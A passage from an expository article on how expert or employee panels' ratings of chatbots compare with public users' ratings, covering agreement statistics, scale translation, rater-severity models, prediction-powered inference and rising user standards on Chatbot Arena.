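Only one user holds each conversation, so nobody can check whether a second user would have felt the same. The nearest substitute is to have several members of the public read the conversation, which measures how well readers agree. Finch and Choi had one user and one expert rate each conversation, so they could not measure agreement within either group. Their kappa of 0.22 could mean that the expert had unusual tastes or that any two people would have disagreed as often.

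Agreement also depends on which conversations are chosen. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts and crowd workers at sorting texts into categories, a different task from rating chatbots. The experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts that language models had labelled alike, but on only 60% of those the models had labelled differently. Crowd workers' agreement was fairly low on both kinds. Experts can therefore disagree because the material is ambiguous, while disagreement over easy cases is more likely to come from carelessness or a lack of training. A company should measure agreement within and between its groups on the same conversations, because otherwise it may mistake disagreement caused by difficult conversations for a difference in taste.

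### Judging someone else's conversation

Finch and Choi's expert gave lower ratings than the users, averaging 2.42 against their 3.00. The expert gave 36 conversations the lowest rating and three the highest, while users had given each of those ratings to 20 conversations. The users' average was 3.00 because the sample included equal numbers of each rating. Users' ratings of that year's finalists averaged over 3.5, so the sample had a larger share of unhappy users than ordinary traffic. The gap of 0.58 is therefore a poor estimate of the usual gap, and may well be too small, because selecting conversations with low ratings partly selects users in a bad mood, and an expert with the same tastes as the users would have rated many of those conversations higher than they did.

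The expert also rated seven specific qualities, including relevance. The expert's average relevance rating was 1.94 for conversations the expert rated 1 overall and 4.33 for those the expert rated 5. When the conversations are grouped by users' overall ratings instead, the average rises only from 2.20 to 3.30. Users may have cared less than the expert about whether replies stayed on the subject. But the same person gave both the relevance ratings and the expert's overall ratings, so a halo effect could also explain the stronger link between them.

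Finch and Choi suspect that outsiders cannot tell how a conversation felt to the person having it, but *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) recommends using experts instead of users. Its data came from a lab study in which 38 people made 128 calls to Let's Go, a telephone bus information service in Pittsburgh. The callers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 throughout each call, which produced ratings for 2,897 exchanges. The experts, who were advanced students of computer science and engineering, listened to recordings and rated the same exchanges as if they were the caller. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5.

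Ultes and colleagues accept that only users can say how satisfied they are, but argue for using experts on mostly practical grounds. To rate every exchange, a caller has to press a key or speak, which disrupts the call, makes it longer and more expensive, and may discourage the caller from ringing again. Experts can rate recordings without disturbing callers. Because the two sets of ratings were so similar, they concluded that experts' ratings were good enough for most purposes, such as helping a system adjust during a call. They add that programs could predict the experts' ratings more accurately than the users'.

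That last point is weak, since a target can be easy to predict and still be the wrong one. Their own experiment shows the problem. They trained five programs on the experts' ratings and tested them against the users'. For an average user rating, the programs predicted the correct number 34% to 35% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Programs trained on users' ratings were correct 36% to 50% of the time. Yet both sets were about equally good at ranking exchanges as users did, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 for the expert-trained programs and 0.48 to 0.61 for the user-trained ones. So the experts' ratings were a fairly good guide to how users ranked exchanges, but a less reliable guide to their exact scores.

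The agreement in the bus study is also higher than a company should expect for open-ended chat. The weighted kappa gave credit for near misses, so it can't be compared directly with Finch and Choi's 0.13. The expert score was the median of several people's ratings, which reduces the effect of individual taste. Every call began with a rating of 5, because nothing could have gone wrong yet, so some of the agreement was automatic. Above all, it is much easier to hear that a bus service has misunderstood the name of a stop than to hear whether someone enjoyed talking about films.

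*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between Alexa customers and Gunrock, the 2018 Alexa Prize winner. The customers had rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again. Two researchers with experience of conversational systems then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and decided which one in each pair would have made them more likely to come back if they had been the user. This is close to the question the customers answered, so the wording can explain little of the disagreement between the researchers and the customers.

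The researchers and the customers' ratings pointed in opposite directions for about a third of the 403 pairs that Liang and colleagues analysed.

| Difference between the two users' ratings | Pairs on which the experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When the two ratings in a pair differed by one point, the experts preferred the higher-rated conversation only slightly more often than chance. This is partly because the ratings generally came from different customers, so a one-point difference may reflect how strictly each customer rates rather than how much they enjoyed the conversation. A four-point difference is hard to explain by strictness, but the experts still preferred the lower-rated conversation in about one in six of those pairs.

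The two researchers agreed with each other much more closely, with a kappa of 0.83. If they chose each side about equally often, they agreed on about 92% of pairs, compared with about 67% between experts and customers. This suggests that the researchers shared standards that the customers did not. They may have picked up these standards by working together. Liang and colleagues also discarded every pair on which the experts could not tell which conversation was better, so the results cover only the clearer cases.

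Nearly half of the users gave their conversations five stars. When Liang and colleagues showed an expert 50 of the five-star conversations, the expert rated 27 of them four or lower. In one, the chatbot repeatedly failed to recognise the Harry Potter films and misheard the user's favourite superhero film, and the user then said they had to go. Liang and colleagues treat this user's rating as noise. It may be a slip, but the user may also have been amused, or have been rating the idea of a chatbot that talks about films more than its performance, and the transcript can't show which.

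### Votes between two answers

Experts and the public seem to agree more often when each chooses between two written answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the site's votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. One set of 160 battles compared GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13b, and another compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three models are now long out of date.

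In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on a site where people compare programs written by two models. Voters can run and try both programs before they choose. Two programmers with more than five years' experience did the same for 470 of the sessions, without seeing the original votes.

| Study | Raters compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
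| Chiang and colleagues, Llama | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Voters and expert 1 | 80.4% | 50% | 0.61 |
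| | Voters and expert 2 | 86.0% | 50% | 0.72 |
| | The two experts | 83.2% | 49% | 0.67 |

Chiang and colleagues published percentages but no kappas. The kappas in the table are estimates based on how often each group preferred GPT-4-Turbo, assuming no ties. They are rough, because ties would lower chance agreement and raise the kappas, but they still show that the percentages are misleading. GPT-4-Turbo won at least three-quarters of the battles whichever group was judging, so two people who always voted for it without reading the answers would have agreed every time. Agreement of 78% here therefore means much less than 80% on the coding site, where neither side won so predictably.

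Chiang and colleagues say that experts disagreed with each other mostly over questions that have no correct answer, where a case could be made for either reply. They report that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and they attribute most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

This is plausible, since the experts had been told to check facts and the voters had not. But the gap averages 14.5 points in the battles with Llama and only one point in those with GPT-3.5, where the voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. With 160 battles, each percentage has a margin of error of about six or seven points. The voters had also asked the questions themselves, so they sometimes knew better than the experts what a useful answer would be. It would be easier to tell how much of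 the gap came from expertise rather than fact-checking if the experts had judged without a search engine, or the voters with one.

On the coding site, the experts agreed with the voters about as often as with each other, as in VisionArena. This was probably because everyone could see whether a program worked. According to Zhuo and colleagues, most of the remaining disagreements arose when both programs ran but handled inputs or errors differently, so the verdict depended on what the judge tried. The researchers had recruited 15 volunteer programmers to add to the public's votes, so some of the voters were experts too. The result may therefore overstate how well experts match the public.

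### Differences that average out and differences that do not

A panel can agree only weakly with the public on single conversations and still rank chatbots in nearly the same order. Suppose a panel member's rating of a conversation differs from the user's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. The panel is then almost useless for judging one conversation. But over 400 conversations with a chatbot, most of these differences cancel, and the panel's average will typically be off by only 1.5/√400 = 0.075 stars. If the public rates one chatbot 0.3 stars above another, the panel will put them in the wrong order only about one time in 400.

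Liang and colleagues likewise say that many noisy ratings from their customers can show which of two chatbots is better, but cannot reliably identify the bad conversations.

Averaging doesn't correct a misjudgement that the whole panel shares. Suppose Ash is chatty and users enjoy this, but every panel member finds it tiresome and takes off 0.4 stars. The panel will rate Birch 0.1 stars above Ash. Adding conversations, or panel members from the same office, will only make the company more confident in the wrong order.

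A panel's misjudgements are a problem when they affect some chatbots more than others. To check for this, a company can take conversations that both the panel and the user have rated, subtract the user's rating from the panel's, and average the differences for each chatbot. If these averages vary between chatbots by more than random error would explain, the panel is favouring some of them relative to the public.

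Random mistakes in votes do not cancel completely, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. Voters on Chatbot Arena preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. The difference could arise because voters overlooked Llama's factual errors or because they voted carelessly. If the true rate is 88%, reversing 9% of votes at random brings it down to 81%. More votes would not close the gap in either case. But overlooking errors can also change the ranking, because it helps models that write well and get facts wrong.

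### Labelling conversations as satisfying

A company should not use a panel's ratings to judge whether users were satisfied with individual conversations, even if the panel ranks chatbots perfectly. In Finch and Choi's sample, the expert gave 56 conversations a low rating, but half of those users had been reasonably happy. The other 50% were unhappy, only 10 percentage points more than the 40% in the whole sample. The expert also missed 12 of the 40 unhappy users.

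The expert's low ratings would probably be a worse guide to unhappy users in ordinary use, where fewer users are unhappy. The expert gave low ratings to 70% of the conversations that users rated low and 47% of the others. Among the customers in Liang and colleagues' study, only 22% gave one or two stars. If the expert's rates stayed the same there, about seven in ten repairs based on the expert's low ratings would go to conversations that the user had not minded. Some of those conversations might still need fixing because of a real fault, such as a false statement, but not because the user was unhappy.

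Having several panel members rate each conversation helps, but only up to a point, because the user's own rating is partly random. If agreement between two members of the public is 0.4, the middle of the range that Wong and colleagues give, even the average of an unlimited panel with exactly the public's tastes would correlate at only √0.4 = 0.63 with one user's rating. A company that wants to know whether a particular user was satisfied therefore has to ask that user.

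The same problem arises when a company trains a program to predict satisfaction. Liang and colleagues trained one on customers' ratings after removing those that made it worse at matching their experts' choices on 200 pairs of conversations, which they treated as noise. On new pairs, the program agreed with the experts 89% of the time, up from 73% for a similar program trained on the raw ratings. This is a good way to copy expert judgement cheaply, but the improvement does not show that the program predicts customers' satisfaction any better, because the method counts a customer's high rating of a conversation that the experts disliked as an error.

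## Measuring the difference in mean ratings and translating one scale into the other

A company that wants an average public rating of 4.0 before it launches a chatbot needs to know how far its panel's average ratings are from the public's, and whether that gap is steady enough to correct for. The panel's ranking alone isn't enough to predict whether the chatbot will reach 4.0. The best-known figure for such a gap, Amazon's 20%, is ambiguous.

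### What "20% lower" means

If the public's average is 3.0 stars and the panel's is 2.4, the panel's average is 20% lower. But that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. If Amazon had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, the same opinions would have produced averages of 2.0 and 1.4, a gap of 30%. The difference in stars is 0.6 on either scale, so it is the safer number to report.

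Ram and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 20% difference, and Amazon never published the judges' average. They report that the public's average for all 15 chatbots was 2.87 by the end of the semifinals. If they counted from zero, the judges' average was about 2.30. If they counted from one star, the bottom of the scale, it was about 2.50. If they meant 20% of the four stars between the ends of the scale, it was 2.07. The calculations below use 2.30 because counting from zero is the most natural reading.

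### The difference for each chatbot

An overall gap does not show whether the panel marked every chatbot down by a similar amount. To find out, an analyst subtracts the public's average from the panel's for each chatbot. These are the five invented chatbots from the ranking example:

| Chatbot | Public's mean | Panel's mean | Panel minus public | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 3.60 |
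| Birch | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 | 3.15 |
| Cedar | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 2.70 |
| Elm | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 2.75 |
| Fir | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.30 |
| All five | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 2.70 |

The differences have a mean of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.19. With five chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is −0.83 to −0.37. The interval is this narrow only because both groups rated the same chatbots. Treating the averages as two unrelated lists would make it more than five times as wide, because it would then include the large differences in quality between the chatbots.

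The next step is to plot each chatbot as a dot, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. Medical researchers use this, called a Bland–Altman plot, to compare two ways of measuring the same thing. *Agreement Between Resting Energy Expenditure Predictive Formulas and Indirect Calorimetry* follows the usual routine to check formulas for the energy that kidney patients burn at rest against measurements. It tests whether the mean difference is zero, sets limits two standard deviations either side of that mean, and uses a regression to check whether the difference depends on the size of the measurement.

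For the five chatbots, the limits are −0.97 and −0.23. For another chatbot of the same kind, the company could expect the panel's score to be roughly 0.2 to 1.0 stars below the public's. The true limits could be wider, because five chatbots give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The dots form a level band if the panel takes off about the same number of stars from every chatbot, and slope downward if it takes off more from the better ones, as it would with a fixed percentage reduction. The five dots slope down by 0.07 stars for each extra star of quality, with a 95% interval for the slope of −0.45 to 0.31. That interval includes both the slope of zero that a constant reduction would produce and the slope of −0.22 that a fixed 20% reduction would produce, so these data fit either one.

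The horizontal axis shows the average of the two scores because plotting the public's score alone can create a false slope. If a chatbot's public average is too high by chance, its dot moves to the right and the panel also appears harsher toward it. A few such chatbots would make the panel look harshest toward the best ones.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Correlation ignores a constant gap, as the ranking example showed. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient in 1989 that takes the gap into account. Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, define it as

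ρ_c = 2·r·s_x·s_y / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²],

where *r* is Pearson's correlation, *s_x* and *s_y* are the standard deviations of the two groups' averages, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their overall means. It equals 1 only if both groups give every chatbot exactly the same score. It can also be written as *r* × *C*, where *C* is 1 if the groups have the same mean and the same spread, and is lower otherwise.

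In the Alexa Prize, the means were 2.87 and, on the reading above, 2.30. Amazon did not publish the spread between chatbots, and its 0.93 compares rankings, so we have to assume that Pearson's *r* was also 0.93 and that both groups' averages had a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. Then

ρ_c = 2 × 0.93 × 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.57²) = 0.167 / 0.505 = 0.33.

The gap in the means therefore reduces near-perfect agreement to weak agreement. If the judges' average was really 2.50, the coefficient would be 0.52.

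The concordance also depends heavily on the assumed spread, and would be 0.56 if the spread were 0.5 stars instead of 0.3. The five invented chatbots have a slightly larger gap than Amazon's, at 0.60 stars, but their concordance is 0.75 because they differ so much in quality. A company that compares concordance across studies could therefore mistake a wider range of chatbot quality for a better panel.

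*Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, which compares two programs for analysing heart scans, calls Lin's coefficient the most appropriate test of whether two methods are equivalent, and notes that Pearson's correlation used alone misses a departure from the line of equality. Lin's coefficient suits programs that hospitals might use interchangeably, but it is less useful to a company that plans to correct its panel's scores, because it combines the mean gap, which is easy to remove, with scatter, which isn't. Adding 0.57 stars to each of the judges' averages raises the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.93. The company would learn more from the mean gap and the standard deviation of the differences, reported separately.

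The usual significance tests for the coefficient are also unreliable with few items. In Hutson and Yu's simulations with ten pairs of measurements and a true concordance of zero, tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the shape of the data. Their own test, which shuffles the data and rescales the result, had a false positive rate close to 5%.

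### Translating panel scores into public scores

A company can turn panel scores into estimates of public scores in five steps:

1. Run a *bridging study*, in which both groups rate the same chatbots under the same conditions. Some of these chatbots should score near the value that matters for the decision.
2. Choose the form of the translation.
3. Fit it to the two sets of averages.
4. Test it on chatbots left out of the fit.
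5. Report the typical error in that test alongside every translated score.

The simplest translation is a constant shift, which adds the same number of stars to every panel score. A proportion multiplies every score by the same number. A straight line does both, so it can also handle a panel that sees larger or smaller differences between chatbots than the public does. The developers in the study by Finch and colleagues saw larger differences, at least relative to the spread of their ratings. If the differences were also larger in points, a constant shift would exaggerate how differently the public felt about the best and worst chatbots.

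Percentile matching translates the panel's score at each percentile into the public's score at the same percentile, so the panel's median becomes the public's median. It makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between the two sets of scores, but it needs far more than five chatbots and can't translate a panel score higher than any in the bridging study. It also gives the translated scores the public's distribution even if the two groups rank the chatbots quite differently, so the company should check the correlation first.

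The table shows the other three forms fitted to the five invented chatbots. To test them, we leave out one chatbot at a time, fit each form to the other four, and predict the public's score for the one left out. The errors are root mean squares, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Form | Fitted translation | Error on chatbots in the fit | Error on chatbots left out | Panel score equivalent to a public 4.0 |
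|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Panel + 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 3.40 |
| Proportion | Panel × 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.20 |
| Straight line | 0.48 + 1.05 × panel | 0.16 | 0.38 | 3.35 |

The straight line fits the five chatbots best but is the least accurate at predicting the score of a chatbot left out of the fit. Its largest error is for Fir. A line fitted to the other four chatbots is much steeper and predicts a public score of 0.9 for Fir, below the lowest possible rating. A study needs more chatbots to fit a more flexible form.

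Whether a chatbot launches can depend on whether the company translates scores with a proportion or a constant shift. Suppose the panel gives a new chatbot 3.3, and the company requires a public score of 4.0. The proportion translates 3.3 into 4.13, which passes, while the constant shift translates it into 3.90, which fails. The constant shift has the smaller error on left-out chatbots, but the difference is too small to mean much with only five of them, and the proportion happens to be exactly right for Ash, the only one the public rated as high as 4.0. A panel score between 3.2 and 3.4 therefore does not establish whether a chatbot meets the requirement. The company should add more chatbots with public scores near 4.0 to the bridging study, or ask some members of the public to rate the new chatbot.

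The Alexa figures lead to the same problem. The judges' ratings averaged 20% below the public's average of 2.87. A public score of 4.0 would therefore correspond to 3.2 from the judges if they rated every chatbot 20% lower, 3.43 if they took the same number of stars off each one, and 3.08 if they took the same share off each one's stars above the one-star minimum. The three translations agree at 2.87 and diverge as the score rises. A 4.0 was well above the range that Amazon could check in 2017, when even the three finalists averaged only 3.45 by the end of the contest.

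The proportion also fails near the top of the scale. It would translate a judges' score of 4.0, the goal Amazon set for the 2022 contest, into the maximum public rating of 5.0, and any higher score into a rating above 5.0. The constant shift would translate 4.0 into 4.57.

Within the range of the 2017 chatbots, though, translating the judges' scores into the public's could have worked well. With the assumed spread of 0.3 stars and a correlation of 0.93, the differences between the judges' and the public's averages would have a standard deviation of 0.11 stars. A company that read the judges' scores as the public's would have been wrong by 0.57 stars on average, but adding 0.57 to each score would have reduced the typical error to about 0.11.

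### Models of rater severity

A single correction for the whole panel assumes that the panel's membership stays the same. If a harsh member leaves, the panel's average rises even though the chatbots are no better. Examination boards have long had this problem with essay markers, and they often use a *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates how severe each marker is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to ratings of AI-written text. In words, the model is

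ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for score k,

where *P_k* is the probability that the rater gives score *k*, and *P_{k−1}* the probability of the score just below it. The "question" is the quality being rated, such as accuracy, on which high scores may be harder to earn than on grammar. If a rater is equally likely to give a chatbot 3 or 4 stars, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time.

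The same difference in severity lowers ratings less near the ends of the scale. In a five-star example with thresholds one unit apart, a panel one unit more severe than the public gives a chatbot 2.1 stars when the public gives it 3.0, but 4.5 stars when the public gives it 4.8. Translated scores therefore never go above 5, whereas they can when the translation uses a proportion or a constant shift.

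The model can separate harsh raters from bad chatbots only if different raters judge some of the same material. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend this overlap, with three to five raters per answer. A member of the public often rates only one conversation, which is too little to estimate that person's severity. A company can instead treat the public as a single group and estimate each panel member's severity relative to it.

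Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used people's ratings to score social media comments for hatefulness, then held those scores fixed while estimating the severity of nine AI models as raters. A company could likewise fix its chatbots' scores at the public's values, then place its panel members on the public's scale.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a separate scale from the AI ratings alone. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. They then lined up the two scales with a constant to compare how far apart each placed the survey's ten questions. The spacing was similar for mild features such as disrespect and insult, but questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale. A constant that worked at one end would therefore have failed at the other, despite the close agreement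 on order.

Correcting for judges' severity can change which system comes first. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, uses three AI models as judges. In English, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 0.95 points. When the test averaged only the raw scores from judges made by other developers, not every system had the same judges, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first as a result. After a correction for severity, it came second or third, depending on the method, and GPT-5.5 came first. In Chinese, the gap between judges was 0.61 points, which was too small to put the wrong system first.

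Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a similar change, but their evidence is weaker. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models, human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of T5 and of the human writers.

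Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. But most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a version that included all the systems. Some of the reordering could therefore come from comparing scales with different zero points. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it does show how to spot unusual raters. For example, Rater 10, one of the 15, was severe and tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

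### Combining many panel ratings with a few public ones

A bridging study lets a company estimate the public's score for a chatbot that the public has never used. If the company can collect a few public ratings of that chatbot, it is safer to combine them with the panel's ratings. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions. The paper is about machine-learning predictions, but panel ratings can be used in the same way.

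Suppose a company takes a random sample of *n* conversations that users have rated and has its panel rate them too. The panel also rates *N* other conversations, drawn at random from the same traffic, that have no user rating. If *Y* is a user's rating and *f* is the panel's rating of the same conversation, the estimate of the public's average is

estimate = (panel's mean over the N conversations) − (mean of f − Y over the n conversations),

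with a 95% confidence interval of

± 1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the differences between the panel's and the users' ratings, and σ²_f is the variance of the panel's ratings. The first part of the estimate uses all the extra panel ratings, and the second removes the panel's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

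For example, let *n* be 200 and *N* be 2,000. Users rate the 200 conversations 3.50 on average and the panel rates them 2.85, so the panel is 0.65 stars too low. The panel's average for the other 2,000 is 2.80, so the estimate is 2.80 + 0.65 = 3.45. This is slightly below the users' average of 3.50 because the panel rated the 200 conversations higher than the other 2,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to be a little better than usual.

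How much this improves on the 200 user ratings alone depends on how well the panel and the users agree about single conversations. If users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and the panel's have one of 1.0, the margins of error are:

| Correlation on single conversations | 200 user ratings alone | With 2,200 panel ratings | With tuned panel ratings | Equivalent number of user ratings |
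|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | ±0.21 | ±0.21 | ±0.20 | 225 |
| 0.66 | ±0.21 | ±0.16 | ±0.16 | 331 |

Numaya and colleagues found the lower correlation between readers and users for factual chats, and Ultes and colleagues found the higher one for calls to a bus information line. For open-ended chat, then, the panel might have to read 2,200 conversations to save the company from collecting 25 more user ratings, which is worthwhile only if users are extremely hard to reach. Even a panel that ranks whole chatbots very well can be of little use for this method.

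The "tuned" column uses a later version called PPI++. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this version adjusts how much the predictions contribute. The estimate is the users' average plus a weight times the difference between the panel's two averages. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the panel's ratings. In the example, the best weight is about 0.48 for the lower correlation and 0.90 for the higher one.

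Adding more panel ratings soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number, the method is at most as precise as *n*/(1 − *r*²) user ratings alone, which is 228 in the first case and 354 in the second. The company can also use this formula to plan how many user ratings to collect. For a margin of ±0.1 stars, it would need 864 without a panel. With one, it would need at least 758 in the first case and 488 in the second. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) addresses the same planning problem for AI ratings that supplement those of human experts.

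Some researchers try to improve weak predictions by choosing where to use them. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to identify the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 was likely to agree with people. A company could similarly rely on its panel more for conversations with obvious faults than for those where ratings depend on taste.

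The main advantage of prediction-powered inference is that it assumes nothing about the panel's errors. If the panel dislikes this chatbot for reasons the public doesn't share, the difference will show up in the 200 paired ratings and the estimate will account for it. A translation from a bridging study would not account for it.

But the user ratings must come from a random sample of the same traffic. If only delighted or angry users leave a rating, the method will adjust the panel's ratings toward those users' opinions. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain kinds of difference between the two samples, but a company rarely knows exactly how the users who rate differ from those who don't.

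The standard method also assumes that the choice of what people rate does not depend on earlier ratings. Websites that compare chatbots may violate this assumption by collecting more votes on pairs whose winner is still uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to such cases.

### When a translation fails

Translations most often fail because the gap between the panel's and the public's ratings differs between chatbots. The panel rated Ash 0.8 stars lower than the public did, but Elm only 0.3 lower, so no constant shift can be right for both. The error on left-out chatbots is a fair estimate of how much this matters, but only for new chatbots that resemble those in the bridging study. If every chatbot in the study gave short, dry answers, the study provides little evidence about one that jokes and flatters. A company should run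 a new bridging study when it changes its chatbot's style, even if its panel hasn't changed.

Translation also fails when a panel gives nearly everything the top score, because the ratings then barely distinguish one item from another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings of summaries and found that most raters rarely used the low scores and tended to give 7 out of 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may not have been able to tell the scores apart.

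Suppose the public's averages for several chatbots range from 3.5 to 4.5 stars, while the panel's range only from 4.7 to 4.9. Each 0.1 stars on the panel's scale then corresponds to 0.5 on the public's, so a chance error of 0.05 in a panel average becomes an error of 0.25 after translation. Harder test conversations or a scale with more room at the top would spread out the panel's scores. The company could also ask the panel to pick the better answer in each pair, but it would then have no scores to translate.

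The third cause of failure is a change in one group's standards after the bridging study. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that exam raters' severity can drift and needs monitoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that a rating may depend on what the rater has already seen, and that most severity models ignore the order of the ratings. The best evidence that the public's standards for chatbots change comes from Chatbot Arena.

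### Rising standards in Chatbot Arena votes

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* investigates why users so often complain that an AI model has got worse. To tell whether the model or its users had changed, the researchers looked at how often voters on Chatbot Arena said that both answers were bad.

They kept only votes on models that could not have changed, namely dated versions that developers promise not to alter and models whose files anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models. They then measured how the votes on each pair changed over time. Because they compared each pair only with itself, adding new models and removing old ones could not produce a trend.

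For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The result does not depend on the statistical model. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one of them. Overall, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in an average of 5.3 months.

In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. That share should have fallen toward half if the stronger models had got worse or voters had become careless. A company could therefore have relied on the votes to rank these models throughout the year, even as the public became much less willing to call their answers acceptable.

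Stricter voters are only one possible explanation for the rise. People may also have asked harder questions, but allowing for the language, subject, length and difficulty of the questions reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points for easy questions in English. A developer can also change a model's settings, such as by shortening the limit on its answers, without changing the model itself. For pairs of models whose answers had kept a stable length, the rise was 1.16 points. Changes to the website did not explain the rise, because the share also increased in the periods between those changes.

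The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters, at 1.90 points a month among those seen over at least a month. Newcomers were stricter from the start, and for each month later that people arrived, their first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". So the trend did not come only from easily pleased voters leaving the site. Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher in their next vote, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience rather than through immediate contrast.

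Together, these results are strong evidence that people became harder to satisfy, though the rate is less certain. The public records did not include the text of the questions, so the researchers relied on labels an AI model had given them. As people learned what chatbots could do, they may have asked for more in ways the labels missed. The researchers identified voters by their network address, which several people can share. The rise was also slower, at 1.10 points a month, for the few pairs they could follow for at least six months. The data end in August 2024, and people who visit a website to compare AI models may follow the field more closely than most customers do.

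Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But rising standards cancelled out this improvement, and the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

A company's correction for the difference between its panel's ratings and the public's can become wrong if the two groups' standards rise at different speeds. Employees who try every new model might become stricter faster than customers, or they might keep to written guidelines that never change. Suppose that in January the public gives an old chatbot 3.5 stars and the panel gives it 2.9, so the company adds 0.6 to its panel's scores. By December, the public gives the same unchanged chatbot 3.2 while the panel still gives it 2.9, so the company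 should now add only 0.3. If the panel gives a new chatbot 3.4 and the company still adds 0.6, it will launch the chatbot expecting a public rating of 4.0 and get 3.7.

Testers can correct for changing standards by keeping a few unchanged chatbots in every round and having both groups rate them again. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this idea on 18 models. For each model, the researchers used votes on other models to estimate how much standards changed each month, then subtracted that change. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that saved answers to fixed questions would be an even stricter reference, because people can still ask unchanged chatbots harder questions.

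Whether to remove the change in standards depends on what a company wants to know. To predict how satisfied its customers will be this month, it should use this month's gap between the panel and the public. To find out whether its chatbot has improved since last year, it should have the same people rate the old and new versions in the same week.

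## When experts and the public prefer different answers

A company can correct for a panel that is harsher than the public, as long as both groups prefer the same chatbots. If they prefer different ones, adjusting the panel's overall scores won't recover the public's ranking. Their preferences may differ because they want different things from a chatbot, or because one group notices something the other misses.

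### How two chatbots can change places

Suppose two chatbots, Hazel and Larch, differ in warmth and accuracy. The panel and the public agree on how warm and how accurate each one is, but in their overall scores the public gives warmth a weight of 70% and accuracy 30%, while the panel does the reverse.

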